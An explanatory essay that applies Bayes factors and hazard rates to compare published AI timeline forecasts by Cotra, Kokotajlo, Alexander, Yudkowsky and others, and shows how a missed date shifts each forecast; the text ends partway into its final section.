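# Updating between competing AI timelines: how to turn a disagreement about recent events into a number

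## Timelines, odds and Bayes factors: the background

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a milestone, such as doing most office work. The milestone with the highest stakes is transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters have published timelines for it and for lesser milestones, and their dates differ by years or decades. People plan differently depending on which dates they believe, so they often argue about whose forecast a new event supports.

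In December 2026, that argument depends on two facts: no AI has yet had an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution, and some people had thought there was a real chance of one by about now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and a month later he linked its arrival to profound economic and social effects. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both statements in *Broad Timelines*, Forethought's survey of published timelines. Forecasters also still argue over how well Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the arrival date from the cost of computation, has held up.

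AI has also improved faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts and the public all underestimated progress. Those who overestimated it were mostly the heads of AI companies, and they did so only slightly. Todd had guessed that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they scored 94% by September.

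The lack of a large effect on GDP or employment so far doesn't favour either short or long timelines, because both camps expected it, as did most forecasters, including Todd. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI would get much better very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, of which there is little sign so far. The claim that progress was faster than expected also needs qualifying. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath and a result of 40.7%. The one bad miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where models scored 82% against a forecast of 62%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the best-known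 forecasts implied.

### A timeline is a distribution

A careful forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution, although people usually quote a single year. The distribution gives each coming year some chance of being the arrival date and leaves some probability for the far future or never. The cumulative probability is the chance of arrival by a given date, found by adding up the chances until then. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%. The mode, or most likely year, is the single year with the highest probability, which can still be quite low.

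Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for believing in short timelines, still spread his forecast over decades. Ord reproduces his distribution, as it stood earlier in 2026, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode was 2028, but the cumulative probability by then was only 27%. The median was 2030. Kokotajlo gave 10% to arrival by about 2027 and another 10% to arrival after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because the milestone can't arrive before today but could be decades away.

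Confusing the mode with the median seriously distorts arguments about who was right. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 when the scenario came out. *AI 2027* kept its date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other co-authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Ord still expects many people to declare the whole view discredited when 2027 ends.

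Respondents to the large AI Impacts survey of AI researchers each give three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst then fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. A survey can therefore yield a cumulative probability for 2026 even if no respondent thought about 2026, and that probability depends partly on the analyst's choice of curve.

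Non-arrival is the observation that AI has not reached a milestone by a given date. A forecaster's probability of non-arrival is 1 minus their cumulative probability of arrival by that date. Their distribution also gives the hazard rate, which is the probability of arrival in the next short period, given no arrival so far.

### Arrival of what?

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows which milestone it refers to, and the common milestones are not interchangeable. The most loosely defined is "AGI", artificial general intelligence. Ord mentions a piece in *Nature* arguing that the AI of early 2026 already qualified. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026), Alexander sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

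Other milestones concern AI research itself. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a much higher bar, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Either could exist inside one company while the rest of the economy had changed little from the year before.

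Alexander gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. On those odds, the quiet labour market of 2026 is weak evidence about how close AGI is. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a similar point about evidence that AI research is speeding up. Many people with long timelines expect progress to stall after AI research speeds up, for lack of data from other fields, so this evidence doesn't address their reason for doubt.

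Small changes in a question's wording can move the forecast date by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately about the automation of every occupation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the respondents' probability reached 50% in 2042 for every task and in 2098 for every occupation. The gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. If one person gives a date for "every task" and another for "every occupation", their dates may differ by half a century even if they don't disagree.

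### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the change that an observation should make to the relative weight of two hypotheses. Call the hypotheses A and B and the observation E. The probability of A after seeing E is the probability of A beforehand, times the probability of E if A is true, divided by the overall probability of E. The same goes for B. Divide the one by the other and the overall probability of E cancels, which is lucky, since it is usually the hardest part to estimate:

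P(A given E) / P(B given E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E given A) / P(E given B))

The ratio on the left is the posterior odds. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the relative weight of the hypotheses before the observation. The last ratio is the Bayes factor, which is the probability one side gave to what happened divided by the probability the other side gave it.

Suppose one weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain and another gives 40%, and it rains. The Bayes factor is 0.8/0.4 = 2 in favour of the forecaster who said 80%. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right, odds of 1:1, should now favour that forecaster by 2:1, a probability of 67%. Someone who had favoured the 40% forecaster by 4:1 should now favour them by only 2:1. Both people should shift by the same factor, but they still disagree because they started with different odds.

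A dry day would have been stronger evidence. The forecasters put the probability of no rain at 20% and 60%, so the factor would have been 3 in favour of the one who gave rain a 40% chance.

Bayes factors multiply as evidence accumulates, provided each new probability takes the earlier results into account. Adding their logarithms is often easier. Base-2 logarithms are measured in bits, so a factor of 2 is one bit, a factor of 4 is two bits, and the factor of 3 from the dry day is about 1.6 bits. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The scores on the rainy day are −0.32 and −1.32 bits, and their difference, one bit, is the logarithm of the Bayes factor.

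A Bayes factor requires numerical forecasts. "Most likely in 2026 or 2027" could mean 51% or 90%, and the Bayes factor would be very different in each case. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to fix this by defining more precisely the "powerful AI" that Anthropic had predicted for early 2027, then put the probability at about 6%. That supplies the sceptic's half of the ratio, but Anthropic's half is still expressed only in words. A Bayes factor also doesn't show that the winning forecast was good, because it compares only two forecasts. In the weather example, a third forecaster who had said 95% would have beaten both of the others.

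### Three questions about one event

People who argue over a forecast tend to run together three questions:

- Which forecast did better on this event?
- How should each forecaster now revise their own distribution?
- Whom should an onlooker trust more in future?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Another quarter gave only 30%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation of the result could take several years.

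If the solution holds up, the optimists' forecast did better by a factor of 0.81/0.30 = 2.7, or about 1.4 bits. This ratio ignores timing, because the question treated a solution in 2026 the same as one in 2039. An expert who gave an 81% chance of a solution by 2040 may have given almost no chance of one by 2026.

An expert who gave the proof a 30% chance needs a different calculation to revise their own timeline, one that doesn't use the rival's 81%. Its hypotheses are possible arrival dates. For each date, the expert multiplies the probability they had given it by the probability of seeing such a proof if that date were the true one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose they had put 30% on transformative AI before 2035, and thought the proof twice as likely in that case as otherwise. Their odds go from 3:7 to 6:7, and their probability rises from 30% to 46%. Another expert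 who also gave the proof a 30% chance might regard mathematics as a special case, where AI does well because answers are easy to check. If they think the proof about equally likely either way, their timeline should hardly move.

Deciding how much to trust a forecaster is harder still. An onlooker who moves from even odds to 2.7:1 because of this one result is assuming that skill at predicting the date of a mathematical proof carries over to predicting the date of an economic upheaval. It may carry over a little. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, gave only a 7% chance that a Millennium problem would be solved by December 2027. The solution counts against that forecast, but most people would treat it as evidence for short timelines.

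### How wide the disagreement is

The table sets out some of the timelines that people were arguing over in 2026. The survey answers date from December 2024.

| Whose timeline | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | As good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027 | 2030 | 90% only after 2050 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | 2034 | 75% by 2045 |
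| Ord, 2026 | Powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% within 3 years | 2038 | 90% within 100 years |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | – | 2042 | – |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | – | 2045 | – |

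The medians span fifteen years, partly because the forecasts use different milestones. Each person's own uncertainty is larger than this disagreement. Ord's middle 80% covers nearly a century, and Kokotajlo's covers more than two decades. Ord argues that everyone should hold broad timelines, because when well-informed people keep disagreeing, a narrow forecast requires great confidence that most of them are wrong.

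These forecasts also change quickly. Kokotajlo's row is already out of date, because in November 2026 he, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 to between 35% and 65%. Others, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he agreed with the direction of the shift but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

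The labels "short" and "long" don't show how much two timelines overlap. Ord compared 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil of when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same general shape and covered many of the same years. When two distributions overlap that much, both forecasters give similar probabilities to most of what can happen in any one year, so the Bayes factor between them stays close to 1.

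## What it is worth that transformative AI has not arrived by a date

If 2027 ends without transformative AI, how much that should count against the short-timeline forecasters depends only on the probability each side gave of it arriving by then.

Call the forecaster with the shorter timeline A and the one with the longer timeline B, and write p_A and p_B for their probabilities of arrival by the date. Each gave non-arrival the remaining probability, so if the date passes without transformative AI, the Bayes factor in B's favour is:

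(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A)

If transformative AI does arrive in time, the Bayes factor in A's favour is p_A / p_B.

Suppose A gave a 20% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date, and B gave 2%. Non-arrival favours B by a factor of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, or 0.29 bits. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally should move only slightly, to about 55% for B. Arrival would have favoured A by a factor of 0.20/0.02 = 10, or 3.3 bits, and would have moved the same onlooker to 91% for A.

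If B's probabilities are correct, A can't expect to gain anything by making the bolder forecast, even though A's possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. There is a 2% chance of multiplying A's odds by 10 and a 98% chance of multiplying them by 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82, so the average multiplier is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

The formula covers every year up to the date, so its results for successive dates should not be multiplied together. Suppose A gave a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and 40% by the end of 2028, while B gave 2% and 5%. Non-arrival by the end of 2026 favours B by a factor of 0.98/0.80 = 1.225, and non-arrival by the end of 2028 favours B by 0.95/0.60 = 1.58 in total. The last two years therefore add a factor of 1.58/1.225 = 1.29. Multiplying 1.225 by 1.58 would count the years to 2026 twice.

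### The most that a missed date can count against a forecaster

B can't give non-arrival a probability above 1, so the top of the fraction is never more than 1:

(1 − p_B) / (1 − p_A) ≤ 1 / (1 − p_A)

The largest possible penalty for A therefore depends only on A's own forecast. A can lose by a factor of k only if A gave arrival a probability of at least 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for a factor of 2 and 90% for a factor of 10. B's probability makes little difference if it is small. If B had said 0% instead of 2%, the factor in the example would have risen only from 1.225 to 1.25.

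Statisticians have verbal scales for Bayes factors, which help keep numbers like these in proportion, though the cut-offs are only conventions. Harold Jeffreys proposed the best-known scale in *Theory of Probability*. On it, a factor below about 3.2 is "not worth more than a bare mention", 3.2 to 10 is substantial, 10 to about 32 is strong, 32 to 100 is very strong, and anything higher is decisive. Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery revised the scale in their 1995 review *Bayes Factors*. They kept Jeffreys' wording for the lowest grade but ended it at 3, then called factors from 3 to 20 positive, 20 to 150 strong, and above 150 very strong.

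| A's probability of arrival by the date | Largest factor against A | Bits | Even odds become, at most | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.07 | 51:49 | bare mention | bare mention |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.32 | 56:44 | bare mention | bare mention |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 67:33 | bare mention | bare mention |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 80:20 | substantial | positive |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 | 91:9 | strong (just) | positive |
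| 95% | 20 | 4.3 | 95:5 | strong | strong (just) |

The absence of transformative AI by a given date is evidence of the bottom grade on both scales unless A had given arrival by then a chance of at least about two in three. None of the timelines in the earlier table gives a chance close to that for any date up to the end of 2027.

Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 shows how slowly evidence builds up even against a short timeline. In the essay that Forethought published, Ord divides that forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 without transformative AI, that will favor a rival forecast over Kokotajlo's by a factor of at most 1/0.72 = 1.4. The limit rises to 2.7 by January 2033 and 4.2 by January 2037 if it still hasn't arrived. The factor reaches these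 limits only if the rival was certain that transformative AI would not arrive by then, so it would be smaller for any real rival.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues give a newer and higher estimate, a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028, so a miss would count more against it. If 2028 begins without such AI, the Bayes factor against the forecast is at most 1.5 for someone who said 35% and at most 2.9 for someone who said 65%. Even a factor of 2.9 is still classed as "not worth more than a bare mention".

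Amodei's forecast could lose much more support from non-arrival, though not in 2027. In the February 2025 statement that Ord quotes, Amodei also said that AI amounting to a country of geniuses would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, non-arrival by the end of 2030 could count against him by a factor of up to 20. Against a rival who had given a 40% chance by then, the factor would be 0.60/0.05 = 12, which is strong on Jeffreys' scale.

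### Reading the probability off a published forecast

Forecasters usually publish quantiles, which are dates paired with cumulative probabilities, such as 10% by one year and 50% by another. These rarely include the exact date one needs. For a date between two quantiles, a straight line between them usually gives a good enough estimate. For a date before the earliest quantile, that quantile's probability is the maximum. If someone gave 10% by 2032, they gave no more than 10% by 2026, so non-arrival by 2026 can count against them by a factor of at most 1/0.90 ≈ 1.11.

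Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) is a good forecast to practise on because people have argued over it so much. It estimated when somebody would first be able to afford the computation to train a transformative model. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that probably controlled most of the money in AI safety. Scott Alexander explained her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022).

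Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) per second, and allowed for AI being about ten times less efficient. It was harder to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. She did this in six ways, each based on some fact about biology or existing neural networks, and gave each a weight.

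| Basis for the estimate | Training computation, FLOP | Cost at 2020 prices | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a human brain does between birth and adulthood | 10^24 | $10 million | 5% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within minutes | 10^30 | $10 trillion | 20% |
| Neural network that gets feedback within hours | 10^33 | $10 quadrillion | 30% |
| Size of the human genome | 10^33 | $10 quadrillion | 10% |
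| Neural network that gets feedback only after years | 10^36 | $10 quintillion | 15% |
| All the computation in animal evolution | 10^41 | $10^24 | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

These costs fall over time, while budgets grow. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would cut the amount of computation required about tenfold per decade. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. On those assumptions, the $10 quadrillion model costs about $400 billion by 2040, when the largest budget is nearly $200 billion, and the budget matches the cost about a year later. This is roughly why her forecast gave the highest probabilities,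 a little over 2% per year, to 2038 through 2045, and so little to the 2020s. Only the lowest of the six estimates would have made training affordable immediately, and Cotra gave it a weight of 5% because OpenAI had used nearly that much computation on its language model GPT-3 without getting anything transformative.

In the model, the probability that training would be affordable reached 10% by about 2032, 50% by 2053 and 78% by 2100. The figure for 2036 can be estimated by linear interpolation between the first two points. 2036 is 4 years into a 21-year gap over which the probability rises by 40 percentage points, so the estimate is 10% + (4/21 × 40%) = 17.6%, close to the model's own figure of 17.36%. Interpolation would be less reliable between 2053 and 2100, where the quantiles are far apart and the curve flattens.

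The model gave a 5.23% probability that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2028, and 7.72% by 2030. Somebody would still have to build and train the system, so the probability of arrival by each date should be somewhat lower. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) rounded her 2020 forecast to about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She described these figures as close to what she had believed in 2020, although by 2022 she had shortened her timelines considerably.

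### The argument over "Bayes points"

In February 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up this forecast in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, an essay about handing safety research to AI systems. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He asked how people could train an AI to give better advice than they could recognise. As an example, he imagined Open Philanthropy in 2020 trying to train an AI to say honestly whether the organisation's "doctrine" of AGI in 2050 came from groundless thinking and social conformity.

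Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and a friend of Cotra's, replied that Yudkowsky was overstating how many "Bayes points" he had won against her report. Cotra had given AGI a 15% chance before 2036, with little of that in the first few years, so perhaps 10% for the period from 2025 to 2036. Few groups would have given a far higher figure, but some might have said 40%. If AGI arrives in that period, those groups will have beaten Cotra by a factor of 0.40/0.10 = 4, or two bits. Shlegeris considered that better than Cotra's forecast, but not massively so. A factor of 4 is "substantial" evidence on Jeffreys's scale and "positive" evidence on Kass and Raftery's.

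Shlegeris also thought that AGI might well not arrive by 2036. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Cotra by a factor of 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, or 0.58 bits. Someone who started at even odds would move to 60:40 in her favour, a shift barely worth mentioning.

The 40% was a guess, but it has some support. In 2017 MIRI, which was not complacent about AI, said its staff collectively gave "medium-to-high probability" to no AGI by, for example, 2035. If that meant between 50% and 70%, the staff gave arrival between 30% and 50%. AGI's arrival would then favor the staff's forecast over Cotra's 10% by a factor of 3 to 5, and its absence would favor Cotra's by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. These ranges are rough because the staff's forecast covered a longer period than 2025 to 2036.

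Cotra's 10% is rough too. Another commenter looked up the model's figures, 7.72% by 2030 and 17.36% by 2036, and guessed that they were within a factor of two of her probabilities of actual arrival. The model gave only 5.23% by 2028, so it gave more than 12% to the years from 2025 to 2036. With 12% in place of 10%, the short-timeline groups would win by 3.3 instead of 4. But the delay between being able to afford a model and training it lowers the probability, so 10% seems reasonable.

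Shlegeris pointed out that some people with short timelines had put substantial probability on AGI arriving by 2025, which worsens their record. Suppose that in 2020 someone gave 25% to arrival before 2025 and 30% to arrival between 2025 and 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2025, their probability for the second period rises to 40%, because 30% is 40% of the remaining 75%. But a fair comparison with Cotra has to start in 2020, when both forecasts existed. On that basis, if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2036, they beat Cotra by a factor of 0.30/0.10 = 3, rather than 4. If it hasn't arrived by 2036, they lose by a factor of 0.85/0.45 = 1.9, rather than 1.5.

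All of these calculations treat AGI and transformative AI as the same thing, but Cotra forecast transformative AI, while commenters in the thread mostly wrote "AGI". If AGI arrives in 2034 but the economic upheaval comes in 2039, a short-timeline forecaster will have been right about AGI by 2036, and so will Cotra, who put 85% on transformative AI not arriving by then. There would be no single event on which to compare their forecasts.

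Yudkowsky objected more to the method than to the score. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), he rejected the whole approach of estimating AI's arrival from biology. Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will travel through space. The scientist notes that the moon travels through space, measures it, and concludes that space travel will begin when shipyards can build ships as large as the moon. Such a method might give nearly the right date, but only by luck. Yudkowsky later summarised his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on a direction, her timelines were too long. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025), he also rejected the defence that Open Philanthropy had conceded a 10% chance by 2036.

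The criticism of the method could be right whatever happens by 2036. But "too long" gives only a direction, so it doesn't yield a Bayes factor, and other people have tried to supply a number for Yudkowsky. In 2017 he bet the economist Bryan Caplan at even odds that the world would end by 2030, though Alexander says Yudkowsky wasn't entirely serious. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then might have "a fair chance" of their child living to see kindergarten. One commenter in the February 2025 thread combined the kindergarten remark with two of Yudkowsky's essays and his bets on Manifold, a prediction market, to get a median of 2029, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

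Suppose Yudkowsky gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. His actual figure should be higher if he meant the bet with Caplan literally, because AI has to arrive before it can end the world. The model gives 7.72%, so arrival by 2030 would favour him by a factor of 0.50/0.0772 = 6.5, or 2.7 bits. Non-arrival would favour Cotra by a factor of 0.92/0.50 = 1.8, or 0.9 bits. Arrival would therefore favour Yudkowsky by more than Shlegeris allowed. But he has never endorsed the 50% figure, and anyone who would count arrival by 2030 in his favour on that basis has to count non-arrival against him.

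Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so on this test alone Cotra does slightly better than anyone who gave it a higher probability of arriving by then. Few people still defend her dates, however. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concluded that a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, though he credited her with foreseeing the AI boom and with being right in most of the disputes over her assumptions. People reach his conclusion about the dates from other evidence, chiefly how quickly AI has improved, which can easily outweigh a factor of 1.1 or 1.2 from non-arrival.

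### Why comparing medians exaggerates the disagreement

In the same comment, Shlegeris made the more general point that disagreements about timelines often look more extreme when people compare medians instead of probabilities of arrival by a particular date. Two forecasts with medians of 2030 and 2050 may differ much less in the probability they give to arrival by an earlier date, and by that date, events have tested only that earlier part of each distribution.

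The effect is easiest to see if both forecasters believe in a hazard rate that never changes. The probability of non-arrival then halves every m years, where m is the number of years until the forecaster's median. After t years it is 2^(−t/m). Dividing B's probability by A's and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the evidence from non-arrival:

bits in favour of B = t × (1/m_A − 1/m_B)

If A's median is 10 years away and B's is 30, and both assume a constant hazard, then t years of non-arrival favor B by t/15 bits. One year is worth 0.07 bits, a factor of 1.05. Reaching a factor of 2 takes 15 years, which is five years after A's median. Timelines that start slowly, as Cotra's did, give arrival in the first few years even less probability than a constant hazard would, so the early evidence between two such timelines can be weaker still.

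Cotra, for example, had by early 2025 put the chance at about 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, although for a substantially weaker milestone than the one in her report. That moved her median about twenty years earlier. If AI of that kind has not arrived by 2028, the evidence favours the 2020 model over the newer forecast by a factor of only 0.948/0.75 = 1.26, or 0.34 bits. Arrival by 2028 would favour the newer forecast by a factor of 0.25/0.0523 = 4.8, or 2.3 bits. Both figures are rough because the milestones differ, but neither looks large enough to settle the disagreement on its own.

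A commenter objected to the phrase "AGI in 2050" with a comparison from life insurance. The median 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live about 30 more years, until 2020, and about 5% of such women died by 2005. Nobody would have said that the insurer believed she would die in 2020. Her death in 2005 wouldn't have shown that the insurer's table was wrong, but it would have been 4-to-1 evidence for a rival table that put her chance of dying by then at 20%. The comparison fails in one important way, because an insurer can check its table against thousands of deaths, whereas transformative AI arrives at most once.

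Medians can also hide a disagreement. Two forecasters could both have a median of 2040 while one gives 5% to arrival by 2030 and the other gives 25%. Arrival by 2030 would then favour the second by a factor of 5, which is more than the short-timeline groups would gain over Cotra on the figures Shlegeris used. Non-arrival would favour the first by a factor of 0.95/0.75 = 1.27.

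## How a missed date changes a forecaster's own timeline

A forecaster who gave some chance of arrival by a date that has now passed has to move that probability to later dates.

Write F(t) for the cumulative probability of arrival by date t, and let s be the date that passed. The forecaster gave F(t) − F(s) to arrival between s and t, and 1 − F(s) to no arrival by s. Dividing one by the other gives the new forecast:

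F(t | no arrival by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

If the predicted AI has not arrived by date s, the forecaster's probability for the missed years drops to zero, and the probability for every later year is multiplied by 1/(1 − F(s)), where F(s) is the probability the forecaster had given to arrival by s. If 2035 was twice as likely as 2045 before the miss, it still is afterwards. The multiplier is also the largest Bayes factor by which non-arrival can count against the forecaster.

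### Cotra's 2022 timeline

Cotra's revised timeline is a good test case because it gave transformative AI a real chance of arriving by 2026. In August 2022, two years after her report, she raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022) reported the change in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, and a commenter suggested adding the 15% chance by 2030 to the title, in case readers thought they were safe until 2040.

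Much of the revision came from rethinking what a transformative model would have to do. Cotra had pictured one that could do almost everything remote workers do, scientific research above all. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, since AI that sped up AI research could soon produce AI that did the rest. This also made it less important for a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, a requirement that had added a lot to the computation she estimated. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten, and progress on some benchmarks had beaten the forecasts. Cotra calculated that going from 15% to 35% meant multiplying the odds by (0.35/0.65)/(0.15/0.85), or about 3.

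Here is what the formula does to her 2022 figures if 2026 ends without transformative AI and she learns nothing else.

| Arrival by the end of | 2022 forecast | After non-arrival by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2030 | 15% | 5.6% |
| 2036 | 35% | 27.8% |
| 2040 | 50% | 44.4% |
| 2050 | 60% | 55.6% |

For example, the figure for 2036 is (35 − 10)/(100 − 10) = 27.8%. Because 50% is halfway between 44.4% and 55.6%, the median moves from 2040 to 2045 by linear interpolation.

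Cotra's odds on arrival by 2036 fall from 35:65 to 25:65, a factor of 1.4. She had raised those odds by 1.6 bits in 2022, and this drop undoes about 0.5 of them. The calculation covers only the effect of the missed date. She also learned other things after 2022, and her dates moved earlier again.

### Why weak evidence can move a median by years

A five-year shift seems large for evidence this weak. Cotra gave non-arrival by 2026 a 90% chance, so observing it multiplies the probability of each later date by only 1/0.90 = 1.11.

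How far Cotra's median moves depends on the shape of her curve. After a miss, the new median is the date when the old curve reaches a level of 50% plus half the lost probability. She loses 10 points, so her new median is the date when her old curve reaches 55%. That curve rises only one point a year in the 2040s, so the extra five points take five years. Between 2036 and 2040 it rises 3.75 points a year, so the same five points would have taken 16 months.

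Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term shows the reverse. If the current term ends in January 2029 without AI that matches top experts, he loses 28 percentage points, almost three times as many as Cotra, but his median moves only from 2030 to early 2033 because his cumulative probability rises steeply over those years. Alexander's forecast is flatter, rising only 25 points between 2034 and 2045. If 2027 ends without AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he loses 25 points, and his median should move from 2034 to about 2039.

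The number of years by which a forecaster's median slips is a poor guide to how wrong they were, and the change in their probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better one.

The flat stretches in Cotra's curve may also be mistakes. Commenters on her update objected that it was very odd to put 10% by 2026, only 5% over the next four years, and then 20% over the six after that. One suggested moving the 10% to 2027 or 2028, which Cotra was tempted to do. Another suggested lowering the 2026 figure to 5%. Someone defended the pattern by suggesting that the growth in computation might run out of room before 2026, leaving a lull afterwards. With 5% by 2026, the missed date would move her median only to the middle of 2043, half as far as with 10%.

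Others objected that the yearly gain in probability dropped suddenly in 2040, from 3.75 points to 1. Cotra replied that companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on training so quickly, and that the gain would slow when the spending increases did. A commenter agreed, but pointed out that one would have to be very sure the slowdown would come right around 2040. This seems right, since anyone unsure of the timing should have a smoother curve, which would make the median slip less. If she had given 70% by 2050 instead of 60%, for instance, the slip would again have been half as long.

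### Whether the wait grows or shrinks

A missed date can only push the median later. The remaining wait, though, can get longer or shorter, depending on the hazard rate.

Biologists who study ageing use the same idea. An old person is much more likely to die in the next year than a young one, so the hazard rises with age and the expected remaining life shrinks. But the naked mole rat has a nearly constant hazard, according to *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging*, so an old mole rat has about as long left as a young one.

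Take three forecasts that all have a median of 10 years from now, and suppose that 5 years pass without arrival.

| Hazard | Probability of no arrival after t years | Hazard per year at the start | Hazard per year after 5 years | Remaining median after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2^(−t/10) | 6.9% | 6.9% | 10 years |
| Rising (a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 12) | exp(−(t/12)²) | 0% | 6.9% | 6.2 years |
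| Falling | 1/(1 + t/10) | 10% | 6.7% | 15 years |

The last column is based on when the probability of no arrival falls to half its value after 5 years. With the falling hazard, that probability is 1/1.5, or two thirds, after 5 years and reaches one third in year 20, 15 years later. With the rising hazard, it is 84% after 5 years and reaches 42% just after year 11.

After 5 years, all three forecasters give the coming year a chance of about 7%, but their estimates of the remaining wait differ by more than a factor of two.

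The constant-hazard forecaster will say "ten years away" today, in five years and in twenty. This is consistent, though people make fun of forecasts like it. The falling-hazard forecaster looks even worse, because each year of waiting makes the median date two years later.

The right hazard shape for AI depends on why the forecaster expects AI to arrive. In Cotra's 2020 model, the hazard rises through the 2020s and 2030s because growing budgets are approaching a falling cost. If the model is right, every year brings arrival closer even though nothing has arrived. Her 2022 figures imply a hazard that rises and then falls. Given no arrival so far, the chance averages 1.4% a year from 2027 to 2030, 4.4% until 2036, 6.4% until 2040, and 2.2% in the 2040s.

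### When the forecaster doesn't know the hazard

A forecaster can have a falling hazard simply because they are unsure how hard the problem is, even if they don't think AI research is becoming less likely to succeed.

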